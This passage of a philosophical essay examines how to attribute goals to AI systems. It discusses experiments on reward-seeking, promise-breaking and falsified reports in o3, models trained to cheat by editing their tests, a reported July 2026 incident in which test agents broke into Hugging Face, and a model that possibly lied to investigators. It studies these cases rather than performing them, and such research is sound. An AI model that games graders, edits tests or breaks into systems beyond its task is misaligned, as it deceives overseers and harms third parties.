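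*The Reasons that Agents Act* therefore adds a definition based on behaviour alone. Roughly, a system intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour when the outcome is guaranteed. This definition agrees with the one based on beliefs if the system acts optimally whatever the experimenter changes, and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. The *CoinRun* program kept running to the end of the level even when researchers put the coin in front of it, so it wasn't running there to get the coin.

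The paper also applies the test to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it gave the first answer to get the user medical help.

Another case was less clear. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, and named it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user how to make explosives. But while the experimenters wanted to change only one fact about the user, naming the explosive may also have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm.

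### Where the system ends

An AI agent usually consists of a model, a prompt and some tools, and it deals with users and perhaps other agents. Any of these may be responsible for an outcome. Suppose a company's chatbot gets many customers to buy an expensive warranty, and we try it with two models and two prompts:

| | Prompt that encourages sales | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% buy the warranty | 10% |
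| Model B | 10% | 10% |

With model A and the sales prompt, replacing either the prompt or the model lowers sales by 70 percentage points. The two effects add up to 140 points, although sales rose by only 70. We can't divide the 70 points between the model and the prompt, because neither has any effect without the other. If the order form ticked the warranty box by default, sales might be 80% in all four cases, and the cause would be the form, which is a tool.

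The intervention test helps when a model is combined with a prompt. If the chatbot stops mentioning the warranty when a customer already has one, something in the chatbot responds to whether the sale is still possible. The prompt can't do this by itself, because it is only text, and model A doesn't promote warranties without the prompt, so it is reasonable to attribute the goal to the two together.

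A system sometimes has a goal that none of its parts has. In a common design for reinforcement learning, one component, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, uses those estimates to choose an action. Kenton and colleagues treat the two as separate agents. The critic's goal is to make accurate estimates, and the actor's is to choose actions the critic rates highly, so neither has reward as its goal. If we treat them as one agent, its goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate, at different levels of detail.

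Their procedure can also draw the boundary too widely. When a person and a robot assistant share a goal, it connects all their decisions to the same valued variable and identifies one agent instead of two. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error and hope to correct it in later work.

Other agents make it harder to tell whether an outcome is due to the system, because they respond to what it does. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two versions of their example with two mice that watch each other as they look for cheese. In the cooperative version, both mice benefit if either finds it, while in the competitive version each wants to reach the cheese first.

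Suppose the competing mice are Anna and Ben, and Anna moves away from the cheese. She may have a poor sense of smell, or she may be bluffing to mislead Ben. If she is bluffing, she is moving away from the cheese because she wants it. Ben has to work out which it is, Anna may anticipate his reasoning, and so on. Since this quickly becomes too hard to compute, Rajcic and Søgaard suggest questioning the assumption that goals inside individual agents cause their behaviour.

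The computation may be intractable, but an experimenter doesn't always need it. If we take Ben out of the maze, a bluffing Anna should go straight to the cheese, while an Anna with a poor nose will do no better than before. This test wouldn't work if Anna cared only about beating Ben, since she would have no reason to go for the cheese once he was gone. We could check for that by putting Ben back and giving him his own piece of cheese.

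### When either of two agents would have been enough

Suppose two AI agents are trying to delete a database, and they send the command at the same moment, when either command would be enough. If we replace one agent's behaviour with random actions, the other still deletes the database, so the difference is 1 − 1 = 0 for each agent. If we replace both, the database almost certainly survives. Under the comparative definition, neither agent had the goal of deleting the database, although the pair did.

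Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a definition of causation designed for problems of this kind. In their example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, but we still want to say that she caused it. The definition lets us hold fixed a fact about what actually happened, in this case that Billy didn't throw. If Suzy hadn't thrown and Billy still hadn't either, the bottle would have stayed whole, so her throw was a cause.

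If both of them throw and both rocks hit, holding Billy's throw fixed doesn't help, because his rock shatters the bottle with or without hers. Under the definition, the two throws together are the cause, and each throw is part of it. Likewise, each of the two AI agents is part of the cause of the deletion.

That shows who contributed to the outcome, but not who was aiming at it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that, under its definition, an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that it believes it can't affect. If the first AI agent was certain that the second would delete the database, the first didn't intentionally cause the deletion. If the first thought the second might fail, it intended to cause the deletion at least in the case where the second failed.

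To identify the first agent's goal, an observer should therefore look at a range of situations, including some in which the second agent does nothing. If the second agent sends the command half the time and the first always sends it, the first raises the probability of deletion from 0.5 to 1. This increase of 0.5 exceeds a threshold of 0.2, so the first agent has the goal even on days when its command makes no difference.

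The more agents contribute to an outcome, the harder it is to tell whether it is due to any one of them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. Each fisherman can reasonably expect the others to overfish whatever he does, so his degree of blameworthiness is very low. The fishermen as a group could have prevented the collapse, so their joint blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide this joint blameworthiness among the fishermen. Similarly, if a thousand AI agents each sent a website a few requests and together made it crash, stopping any one of them would not have prevented the crash. To find out whether an individual agent had the crash as a goal, we would have to see what it does when the website has already crashed, or when it knows that its requests have no effect.

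### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues' experiment with invented documents, described earlier, is an intervention test on real language models. They changed the models' beliefs about the grader rather than the grader itself, because a model can't respond to a change it doesn't know about.

Researchers could put the grader's preference in the prompt, but models may recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model's answer looked as if it cared about the users, but the model had reasoned that it should do what users want because graders would reward that.

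Højmark and colleagues also had to account for models inferring one party's wishes from another's. In early trials, they told models about only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore always gave two parties opposite preferences, then swapped the preferences in a second copy of the model. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so that a model couldn't copy behaviour it had read about.

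Most of the tests used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. The researchers took four versions of o3 from different points in its training and trained 36 copies of each, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions. They measured how much more often a copy followed a style when the grader preferred it and the other party didn't than when the other party preferred it and the grader didn't.

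Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different party (the grader, users or the leadership). On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. For example, when the model trained to please the grader had to choose between the grader and users, swapping their preferences changed its behaviour by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues blame their training of that model, which had leaned towards the grader to begin with, rather than the test. That may be right, but the check was still only partly successful.

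The grader's influence grew during training across the four versions of o3, on average over 14 sets of programming tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, and results were mixed on the other two. Results changed comparatively little when the choice was between two parties other than the grader, which suggests that the later versions hadn't simply become better at absorbing documents.

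The test in which a model could break a promise to a supervisor also shows why the researchers needed two copies. The late version broke its promise about as often after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task as it did before reading any documents. Only the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour much. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting rate, perhaps because both mentioned honesty so often. Comparing either copy with the original model would have mixed this effect with the effect of the grader's supposed preference. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports, the two copies again differed a lot in the late version and only a little in the early version.

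Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned, when trained by Redwood Research, to cheat by editing the tests that scored their code. On one style choice, the cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original. The documents didn't mention this kind of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

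These experiments are much better evidence about goals than a record of high scores, because they show that behaviour changes with beliefs about what the grader rewards. But they cover mostly short programming tasks, and the evidence that this effect grows during training comes from a single training run without safety training. Something the experiments didn't test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the models even more than the grader does. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. If the test found no difference between two copies, the grader might not influence the model, or the model might only have failed to recall the documents during the task.

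The experiments also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or only as a way to protect some other goal from retraining. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because the two look alike while a grader is present. The third step of Kenton and colleagues' procedure suggests a way to separate them. Researchers could write documents in which the grader still scores every answer but the scores no longer affect the model. The model should then keep pleasing the grader if it values approval for its own sake, and stop if it was only protecting another goal.

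## Whether goal attribution depends on the observer

When Højmark and colleagues swapped the grader's supposed preference in their promise-breaking test, the rate at which the early version of o3 broke the promise changed by 16 percentage points. A researcher whose threshold is 10 points will conclude that this version had the goal of pleasing the grader, while one whose threshold is 20 points will conclude that it didn't. The two may agree about every transcript and number, so it isn't obvious what they disagree about or whether either is wrong.

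### Three claims

Someone who says that a goal attribution depends on the observer may mean any of three things.

The relativity claim is that a verdict about whether a system has a goal holds only relative to certain parameters, such as a threshold, but is as objective as any measurement once someone states them. Similarly, a passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train doing 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and people who give different ones disagree only if they mean the same frame of reference. On this view, both researchers are right about o3, one at a threshold of 10 points and the other at 20.

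The interest claim is that the right parameters depend on what the observer wants to know or do. No frame of reference is the right one for measuring speed in general, but a police officer who suspects a driver of speeding should measure speed relative to the road. Likewise, a bank considering whether to let o3 approve loans may have reason to use a lower threshold for attributing goals to it than a historian of AI.

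According to the no-fact claim, people can agree on the parameters and the numbers but still disagree about whether the system really had the goal, with no fact that would make any of them right. Dennett's *True Believers* describes a similar view about beliefs, on which asking whether a person has a certain belief is like asking whether that person has style or talent, which we readily say is a matter of interpretation.

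Someone can accept the interest claim and reject the no-fact claim. Whether a ladder is long enough depends on what its owner wants to reach, but the owner can still be wrong about whether it will reach.

### The argument premise by premise

The argument for observer-dependence has three premises:

1. To say whether a system had a goal, someone has to choose a candidate goal, an interval, a baseline, a threshold and a boundary for the system.
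2. No fact about the system fixes these choices.
3. Different choices lead to different verdicts.

It follows that no fact about the system alone settles whether it had the goal. This argument requires the premise that the observer's choices affect the answer. Stating a table's length also requires a choice, between inches and centimetres, and no fact about the table fixes that choice. But the table's length doesn't depend on the observer, because both units give equivalent answers.

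One objection to premise 1 is that the need for choices comes from the comparative definition, not from goals themselves. A child who says that the cat wants to go out hasn't chosen a baseline. But the child relies on unstated choices, as people do when they call a train fast. To say whether the cat has wanted to go out all morning or only since the dog came in, the child has to pick an interval.

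Other definitions also require choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* starts from four conditions for being an agent, which come mostly from work in philosophy and biology, and argues that someone has to make a choice before applying each of them:

| Condition | What someone has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings | A boundary | A person who feels the way with a stick may or may not include the stick |
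| It is the source of its own actions | A set of causal variables | A wall falls over, but the energy came from a wrecking ball |
| It has a goal | A principle that tells meaningful goals from trivial ones | A broken thermostat that always heats to 20 °C fits the goal of heating to 20 °C |
| It adapts to what it observes | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes |

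An agent has to meet all four conditions, so whether something is an agent depends on all four choices. According to the paper, the same probably holds for other definitions of agency, though it offers no formal proof. Its main claim covers any system, but its claims about the individual conditions are limited to "nearly all" or "many" cases. Those limits are justified, because something that never does anything fails the condition about action whichever variables we choose, and so isn't an agent in any frame.

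One could object to premise 2 that living things have goals of their own. *A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) treats goal-directedness as maintenance biased towards staying viable. A mouse that stops eating dies, whatever anyone chooses, so food seems to be a goal that the mouse's own organisation fixes. This is the best candidate for a fact that fixes a goal independently of the observer, but it doesn't help much with AI, because a chess program runs just as well after losing as after winning. Even for the mouse, someone has to choose a timescale, because one piece of cheese makes no difference to its survival over an hour, but it needs a supply of food to survive a month. People also pursue goals that shorten their lives, as hunger strikers do.

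*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes a necessary condition based on how much a system's processing of its inputs depends on its own earlier states and outputs. If the condition is sound, it can show that a system isn't an agent without anyone having to propose a goal for it. But a system that meets the condition may still not be an agent, and if it is one, the condition doesn't identify its goal.

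Facts about the system do narrow the choices. Flying isn't among the mouse's alternatives, and a chess program's alternatives are the legal moves. Premise 2 is plausible only if "fixes" means "leaves exactly one option".

Premise 3 is false of many ordinary cases. A program that beats grandmasters wins far more often than a player who moves at random, resigns at once or plays like a beginner. This is true over ten games or a thousand, and at any threshold anyone is likely to propose. A defender of the argument can reply that the verdict changes if the baseline is a perfect player, and that someone has to decide which baselines are reasonable in order to rule that one out. That is a fair point, but deciding which baselines are reasonable is much easier than choosing a single one.

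The argument therefore supports the relativity claim for borderline systems, such as the early version of o3. It doesn't support the stronger claim that goal attribution depends on the observer, because its conclusion is only about parameters. Whether a dose of a drug is lethal also depends on a parameter, the weight of the person who takes it, but it doesn't depend on an observer. To show that goal attribution does, we need a reason to think that somebody's interests make some parameters better than others.

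### Usefulness and real patterns

In *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016), the computer scientist Rich Sutton starts from John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, and asks how we can know that something has goals. Drawing on Dennett, Sutton answers that having a goal lies in the relation between a system and an observer. A system seeks a goal if it is more useful to understand it in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms. Sutton again uses the example of a thermostat in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020). Someone who lives in the house sees it as keeping the rooms at a certain temperature, while someone who has come to repair it sees a set of parts.

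This is a form of the interest claim. People can still be right or wrong under it, because whether a description is useful for a given purpose is a matter of fact. A repairer who thinks only about the temperature the thermostat is "trying" to reach won't find the loose wire. The resident and the repairer don't disagree about the thermostat, and each could adopt the other's description if their tasks changed. We can't use Sutton's definition to determine whether the thermostat has a goal apart from any particular observer's purposes.

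Dennett's *True Believers* calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon". According to the longer passage in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, one can discern a belief only by adopting a predictive strategy, the intentional stance, and can confirm that the belief exists only by seeing how well the strategy works. People often take Dennett to hold the no-fact claim, with some basis. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his sketch of a consensus among philosophers that strictly speaking there are no beliefs or desires, though we can hardly do without talking about them.

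*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains how something can be objective and still be visible only from a certain point of view. Dennett prints rectangles of 900 black and white dots, each showing five black bars with some dots changed at random. Listing every dot in a rectangle takes 900 bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than this list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, we can describe the bars briefly and then list the exceptions, which takes about 730 bits. If half are wrong, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, so there is no longer a real pattern.

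A creature with different eyes might never notice the bars, but they would still shorten the description. Dennett makes the same point about people. *The intentional stance*, a university course page, describes Martians who can predict all our movements from physics and never think of us as having beliefs. They would still miss something objective, because some regularities in human behaviour can be described only from the intentional stance. Similarly, a hungry mouse will reach cheese by whichever route is open. Martians who calculated its path through each maze separately would get every path right without noticing that they all lead to the cheese.

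As Dennett presents the disagreement, Richard Rorty thinks that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder, and that we believe in its predictive power because we encourage each other to. Dennett replies that astrology also offers an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on them, only by selling them. People can, however, make money by betting on what others will do, given what they want. This seems a good reply to anyone who holds the no-fact claim about all goals.

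Dennett accepts the no-fact claim in some cases, however. Suppose Brown and Jones each have a short account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants, and both accounts predict her behaviour well, but not perfectly. The two men sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. Each treats his wrong predictions as noise, and over the years they do equally well. Dennett holds that no deeper fact makes one account true and the other false, and that choosing between them is up to the observer. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agrees in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that if no evidence could settle which of two beliefs an animal has, we shouldn't assume that one answer must be right.

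Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the problem, because Brown and Jones would sometimes bet against each other, whereas using a different temperature scale never leads people to expect different weather.

Such ties may be less stable than Dennett suggests. Suppose Brown says that a mouse wants cheese, and Jones says that it wants to be warm. Over 100 choices between left and right, each predicts 80 correctly. They make the same prediction 80 times and are right in 70 of those cases. They disagree in the other 20, and each is right in 10. An observer can combine the two accounts and say that the mouse wants both. This observer is 87.5% confident when cheese and warmth are on the same side and undecided when they aren't. Describing the mouse's choices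 takes about 72 bits with either original account and about 64 with the combined one. The combined account is longer to state, and the saving over 100 choices may not make up for the extra length. Over a thousand choices, the saving is about 87 bits and probably will make up for it.

A tie between two descriptions of a goal can therefore be a reason to look for a third. This doesn't refute Dennett, because the combined account makes no prediction about the choices on which Brown and Jones disagreed. If nothing else about the mouse predicts those choices, there may be no right answer to whether it was seeking cheese or warmth when it made them.

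### Many interpretations of one system

Such ties between rival accounts matter because every system allows at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, and usually many. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* for a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs. They count an interpretation as valid if the system's behaviour would be optimal given those goals and beliefs. A deterministic system always has a trivial interpretation, in which it believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently ruin its chances of achieving its goal.

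Observers can attribute quite different beliefs to the same program, as an example adapted from McGregor and colleagues shows. A program has to get a message through at least once but gets no feedback on whether it has. Its first attempt works nine times in ten. If that attempt succeeds, only channel A can deliver a second copy. If it fails, only channel B works. The program always uses channel B for its second attempt, which is the best policy because channel A could only repeat a success. Everything the program does is consistent with two interpretations. One observer may say that it believes its first attempt failed. Another may say that it believes the first attempt probably worked but sees no value in a second copy.

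McGregor and colleagues consider it a strength that their framework allows many interpretations, because observers can choose how to apply the intentional stance as well as whether to apply it. But the framework allows so many partly because of what it leaves out. It ignores the real environment, so a theorist may attribute any beliefs to a mouse, however false. It also has no way yet to rank interpretations, which McGregor and colleagues call a crucial missing component. They doubt that anyone would ever learn much from the trivial interpretation, and suspect that considering a system's limited memory and computing power would help to rank the others. The proof therefore doesn't establish that all interpretations are equally good.

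Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, such a measurement shows how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself. They add that if we probe for intentional behaviour, we will find it.

That last remark is too strong. A mouse that moves at random has a MEG of zero for getting cheese, so a search for that goal can fail. The main conclusion also depends on what "objective" means. Anyone can check how well a given model fits a given system, just as anyone can check a map's accuracy even though somebody had to draw the map. If Rajcic and Søgaard mean only that the result is relative to the model, they are stating the relativity claim. Their practical advice fits this reading, since they accept that such measures can be useful tools and ask researchers to emphasize the assumptions behind them.

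Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer researchers to watch how behaviour unfolds in realistic simulations, without trying to define or detect goals. This would provide good evidence. But they suggest looking for features such as persistence, and researchers can't say that a system persisted without specifying what it persisted in and for how long.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2024) gives a more realist answer. He proposes that a system is an intentional agent if we can't explain and predict its behaviour without viewing it as one. To the objection that this is only a convenient way of talking, because an AI system is really just a mechanism running an algorithm, List replies that it confuses levels of description. A computer is also just hardware with electricity flowing through it, but no software engineer could work without describing its software, and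 nobody calls software a mere manner of speaking. Political scientists likewise explain votes by what voters want, and would lose most of their explanations if they could mention only neurons.

This test excludes thermostats because, as Orseau and colleagues pointed out, a thermostat's rule is about as simple as its goal. A strong chess program passes because hardly anyone could predict its moves from its code, but good players can often guess them by asking what would help it win.

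List's test is better at showing that a system has goals than at showing which ones. If "wants cheese" and "wants food" explain a mouse's behaviour equally well, we can drop either explanation but not both. Whether an explanation is indispensable may also depend on who is explaining. The Martians don't need our goal-based explanations, and human engineers may one day understand chess programs well enough not to need them either. List could answer, as Dennett does, that they would still be missing a pattern. In that case the pattern makes the attribution true, and our need for the attribution is only evidence that the pattern exists.

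### Three remedies

People who want objective verdicts can try to reduce the effect of the choices, for example by accepting a verdict only if all reasonable parameters lead to it. Suppose any threshold from 0.15 to 0.25 is reasonable, and that both random choice and standing still are reasonable baselines. The mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time beats these baselines by 0.3 and 0.8, so it has the goal under every combination. A mouse that sleeps through the experiment scores −0.5 and 0, so it always lacks the goal. The mouse that tosses a coin scores 0 and 0.5, so the two baselines lead to different verdicts and neither is accepted.

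This lets people in many disputes agree that the answer is undetermined, which is more honest than picking a side. But a single extra parameter can undo a firm verdict. For example, if we also allow the average of equally good mice as a baseline, our first mouse's case becomes undetermined too. The more people we allow to propose parameters, the fewer firm verdicts remain. Still, researchers who can't agree on one threshold can often agree on a range.

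Another remedy is for everyone to adopt a convention in advance. If the field had settled on 20 points before anyone tested o3, the two researchers would have had nothing to argue about. But a convention produces agreement without making the agreed answer correct. When astronomers changed the definition of a planet in 2006, they changed Pluto's classification, but Pluto itself stayed the same. Fixing a list of candidate goals in advance would also leave out the goals nobody has thought of yet, including some of those that matter most.

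The most promising remedy is to compare how well observers predict. Suppose one observer says that a mouse is trying to get cheese, and writes down a probability of 0.8 that it will get the cheese on each of its next 50 choices. A second observer says that it moves at random, and writes down 0.5. If the mouse then gets the cheese 40 times, the first observer's predictions gave the actual sequence of results a probability about 15,000 times as high as the second's did. Both can check this figure, whatever their interests. They need no threshold because they can report the ratio itself, and they need no separate baseline because each prediction is compared with the other.

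The competing observers still have to choose what to predict, since wanting cheese and following smells lead to nearly the same behavior in an ordinary maze. But a disagreement about parameters has a large advantage over one about thresholds, because it leads to a new experiment. Either observer can propose a maze in which the two accounts predict different behavior.

A second difficulty is that an observer with a complete physical model of the mouse would predict its behavior better than any observer who relies on goals. Dennett accepts this, but points out that such predictions usually require far too much computation. A fair comparison therefore has to limit the information and computing power available to each observer, and someone has to choose those limits.

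Some disputes would remain even then. A mouse that picks what it likes best would make the same choices as a mouse with the opposite likes that picks what it likes least, so predicting choices can't tell them apart. Anyone who thinks that having a goal is only a matter of behaviour should accept that there is no fact about which of the two a given mouse is.

### What OpenAI's agents wanted in July 2026

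In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Nobody disputes the break-in, but accounts of the agents' goal differ. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI said that the agents' goal was to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked. Levine describes the goal simply as hacking the site.

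Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Hall, a researcher at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was struck by how much more the agents cared about collective efforts than individual goals. One agent wrote "We should obey collective", stalled for a while, and was then apparently persuaded to try an experiment that would make it fail its own test.

Agents that typed random commands for a week would practically never break into another company's systems, and neither would agents that did nothing. So with either baseline and any reasonable threshold, the group had the goal of breaking in under the comparative definition. The definition doesn't explain why the group had that goal. The accounts are also partly compatible, because an agent can break into a site to learn how the scoring works, and want to know that to get a high score for itself or its group.

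Where the accounts differ is in what the agents would have done if circumstances had been different. Researchers could test this by rerunning the agents in a sealed simulation:

| Two accounts of the goal | Change in the simulation | If the first is right | If the second is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the solutions, or learn how the scoring works | Keep the solutions on one imitation site and the scoring rules on another | They mostly go for the solutions | They mostly go for the scoring rules |
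| Break in for its own sake, or as a means | Supply the same material openly at the start | They break in anyway | They leave the site alone |
| Help the group, or improve their own scores | Make helping the group lower an agent's own score, with nothing in return | They go on helping | They stop |

The existing records may already contain some evidence, because Mother Jones reports that some of the test problems were impossible. An agent looking for solutions would have had none to steal for those problems, while an agent trying to deceive the automatic scoring would have had just as much reason to continue. If agents that knew or suspected their problems were impossible showed as much interest in Hugging Face as agents working on solvable problems, that would favour METR's account.

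METR's conclusion about motive is the best available, but it rests on limited evidence. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI restricted the investigation to the week of the attack, although the episode lasted two months, and let the investigators into its offices for only a few days. To read the records, the investigators relied heavily on one of the AI models that had taken part. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis, which he called "very credulous". The investigators didn't notice the model lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have. The Decoder reports that, before this investigation, METR had asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and study their training data. It also wanted investigators to ask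 whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Such access would allow the reruns in the table, although models might behave differently if they recognised a rerun as a test.

The case gives some support to the relativity claim. The agents might have been seeking information about scoring in the week that METR studied, and something else for much of the other seven weeks. The group might also have had a goal that some of its members lacked, such as the agent that stalled. The case also fits the interest claim, because someone who runs a website and wants to keep such agents out can treat the group as one system, while a developer who wants to retrain them needs to know what each agent would do by itself.

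But the case gives little support to the claim that there is no fact about which goal a system has. OpenAI and METR named different goals, and these would lead to different behavior, which someone with access to the models could check. Better protection for the answer keys would remove much of the temptation if the agents wanted solutions, but it would do little good if they wanted to understand the scoring.

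### Anecdotes about apes and machines

Much of what people know about the agents' goals comes from striking excerpts of their writing, such as the line about obeying the collective. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues caution against relying on this kind of evidence. They compare research on AI "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals that the developers don't share, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They think the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory to test. They warn that research on scheming could repeat these mistakes.

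The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first thought that a chimpanzee called Nim was combining signs into sentences. When he reviewed the video recordings, he found that many of Nim's signs followed prompts from the teachers or copied signs they had just made. The risk of such misreading is greater with language models, because they learn from text in which people constantly explain what they do by what they want. A model may write about sacrifice and loyalty because such words are common in stories about groups, regardless of what produces its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly object to studies that rely on reading models' reasoning, because the reading is highly subjective.

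One reply is that an anecdote can be enough to show that something is possible. A single case shows that AI agents can break into a company that nobody told them to attack. The warning about anecdotes applies to claims about why the agents did it, for which a single case is weak evidence.

The evidence is no longer limited to a few isolated stories. According to The Decoder, METR had documented 44 incidents at major AI companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and about 1,200 agents took part in the events of July. This only partly answers the complaint about the number of cases. People report incidents because they are alarming, so we can't use a collection of them to estimate how often agents behave like this, or how often an agent wrote about the collective and then did nothing for it. Controlled experiments such as the one by Højmark and colleagues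 don't have this weakness, and their conclusions don't depend on how anyone interprets a transcript.

Refusing to attribute goals also has risks. A security team that described July's events only as a series of unexpected commands would have no reason to expect the agents to try another site with information about the scoring next, while a team that accepted METR's account would expect it. If the agents came across such a site and ignored it, the second team would learn that the account was wrong.

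Researchers can test the agents' written reasoning in the same way. They could give one group of readers only the agents' actions and another group both the actions and the reasoning, then ask both groups to predict what each agent did next. If the readers who saw the reasoning predicted no better, the remarks about sacrifice and the collective would be poor evidence of a goal.

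## Whether looking inside the system settles the matter

A mouse that likes cheese and picks the best option makes the same moves as a mouse that dislikes cheese and picks the worst, so nobody can tell them apart by watching them. Many people would expect to find the difference in the mice's brains. On the representational view, a system has a goal if a state inside it represents an outcome and guides its actions towards that outcome.

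This view handles several cases that cause trouble for the comparative definition. The drone with the faulty map has the goal of delivering pizzas, because its software stores the customer's address and steers by it. The beginner who loses every game to a grandmaster still looks for moves that lead to checkmate. A mouse in an empty maze may have an internal state that represents food and keeps the mouse searching. None of them has to do better than random behaviour to have a goal, so an observer who could identify the internal state wouldn't need a baseline.

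### Search as the mark of a goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a widely discussed definition of this kind. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A chess program that looks through possible moves and scores the resulting positions is an optimiser. A bottle cap isn't, because it does no searching itself, though its designer searched among possible ways to keep water in a bottle.

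Every trained system has a purpose, in the sense that training optimised it for something. It has a goal, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, only if it also optimises for something itself. They distinguish the objective such a system uses in its search from its "behavioural objective", which is what an observer with a perfect method would infer from its behaviour. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a brick, but it doesn't search for ways to do so.

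They illustrate why this matters with an imagined program that learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. During training, a program that looks for doors earns the same reward as one that looks for red things. If someone then paints the doors blue and puts red objects elsewhere, the two programs go to different places. An observer who could read the program's objective would know in advance where it would go.

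Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. The AI researcher Richard Ngo considers their definition a promising start, but finds "explicitly represented" hard to apply, since it isn't clear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. Ngo also objects that the definition doesn't distinguish a training algorithm, which improves a network through many small adjustments, from a person who makes plans.

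Ngo nevertheless thinks a definition should describe a system's cognition, meaning how it arrives at its decisions. Almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. Treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires helps only if the observer already knows which goals it is likely to have. People know this about each other but not about a neural network with a trillion parameters. Systems also fail at things they are trying to do, and an observer has to examine how a system chose to find out what it was trying to do when it chose badly.

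Ngo proposes six traits of a highly goal-directed system. It understands that it is part of the world, considers many plans, including long ones, and judges them by their outcomes. It also takes distant effects into account, is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best, and adapts that plan when circumstances change. A calculator probably has none of these traits, while a navigation program that steers drivers around traffic jams judges plans by their outcomes to a limited extent. Under this proposal, goal-directedness doesn't depend entirely on whether a system searches. But each trait is a matter of degree, so an observer who wants a yes-or-no answer needs a threshold for each one and a way to weigh them against each other.

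### Shimi's case for behaviour

Adam Shimi, another AI researcher, argues that goal-directedness is a property of behaviour, meaning everything a system would do in every possible environment rather than a record of what it has done. People ask whether AI systems are goal-directed because they want to know how safe and how competitive they will be, and both depend only on what the systems do. Two systems that always do the same thing are equally safe. Shimi concludes that they are also equally goal-directed, even if one looks up its responses in an enormous table and the other contains a tiny person who thinks. An observer may still look inside a system, but only to work out how it would behave.

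Ngo replied with an analogy to anger. It is useful to know whether people are angry, partly because this helps predict whether they will hit someone. But two equally angry people can differ in how dangerous they are, for example if one of them is tired and goes to bed instead. So a concept can help predict behaviour without being defined by it. Anger also includes things that others can't see, such as imagining a fight, and people can pretend to be angry. Shimi answered that if a pretender would act exactly like an angry person in every situation, the difference doesn't matter to anyone who only wants to predict punches. Shimi conceded that the argument from safety probably fails, but still held that systems that behave the same way should get the same verdict.

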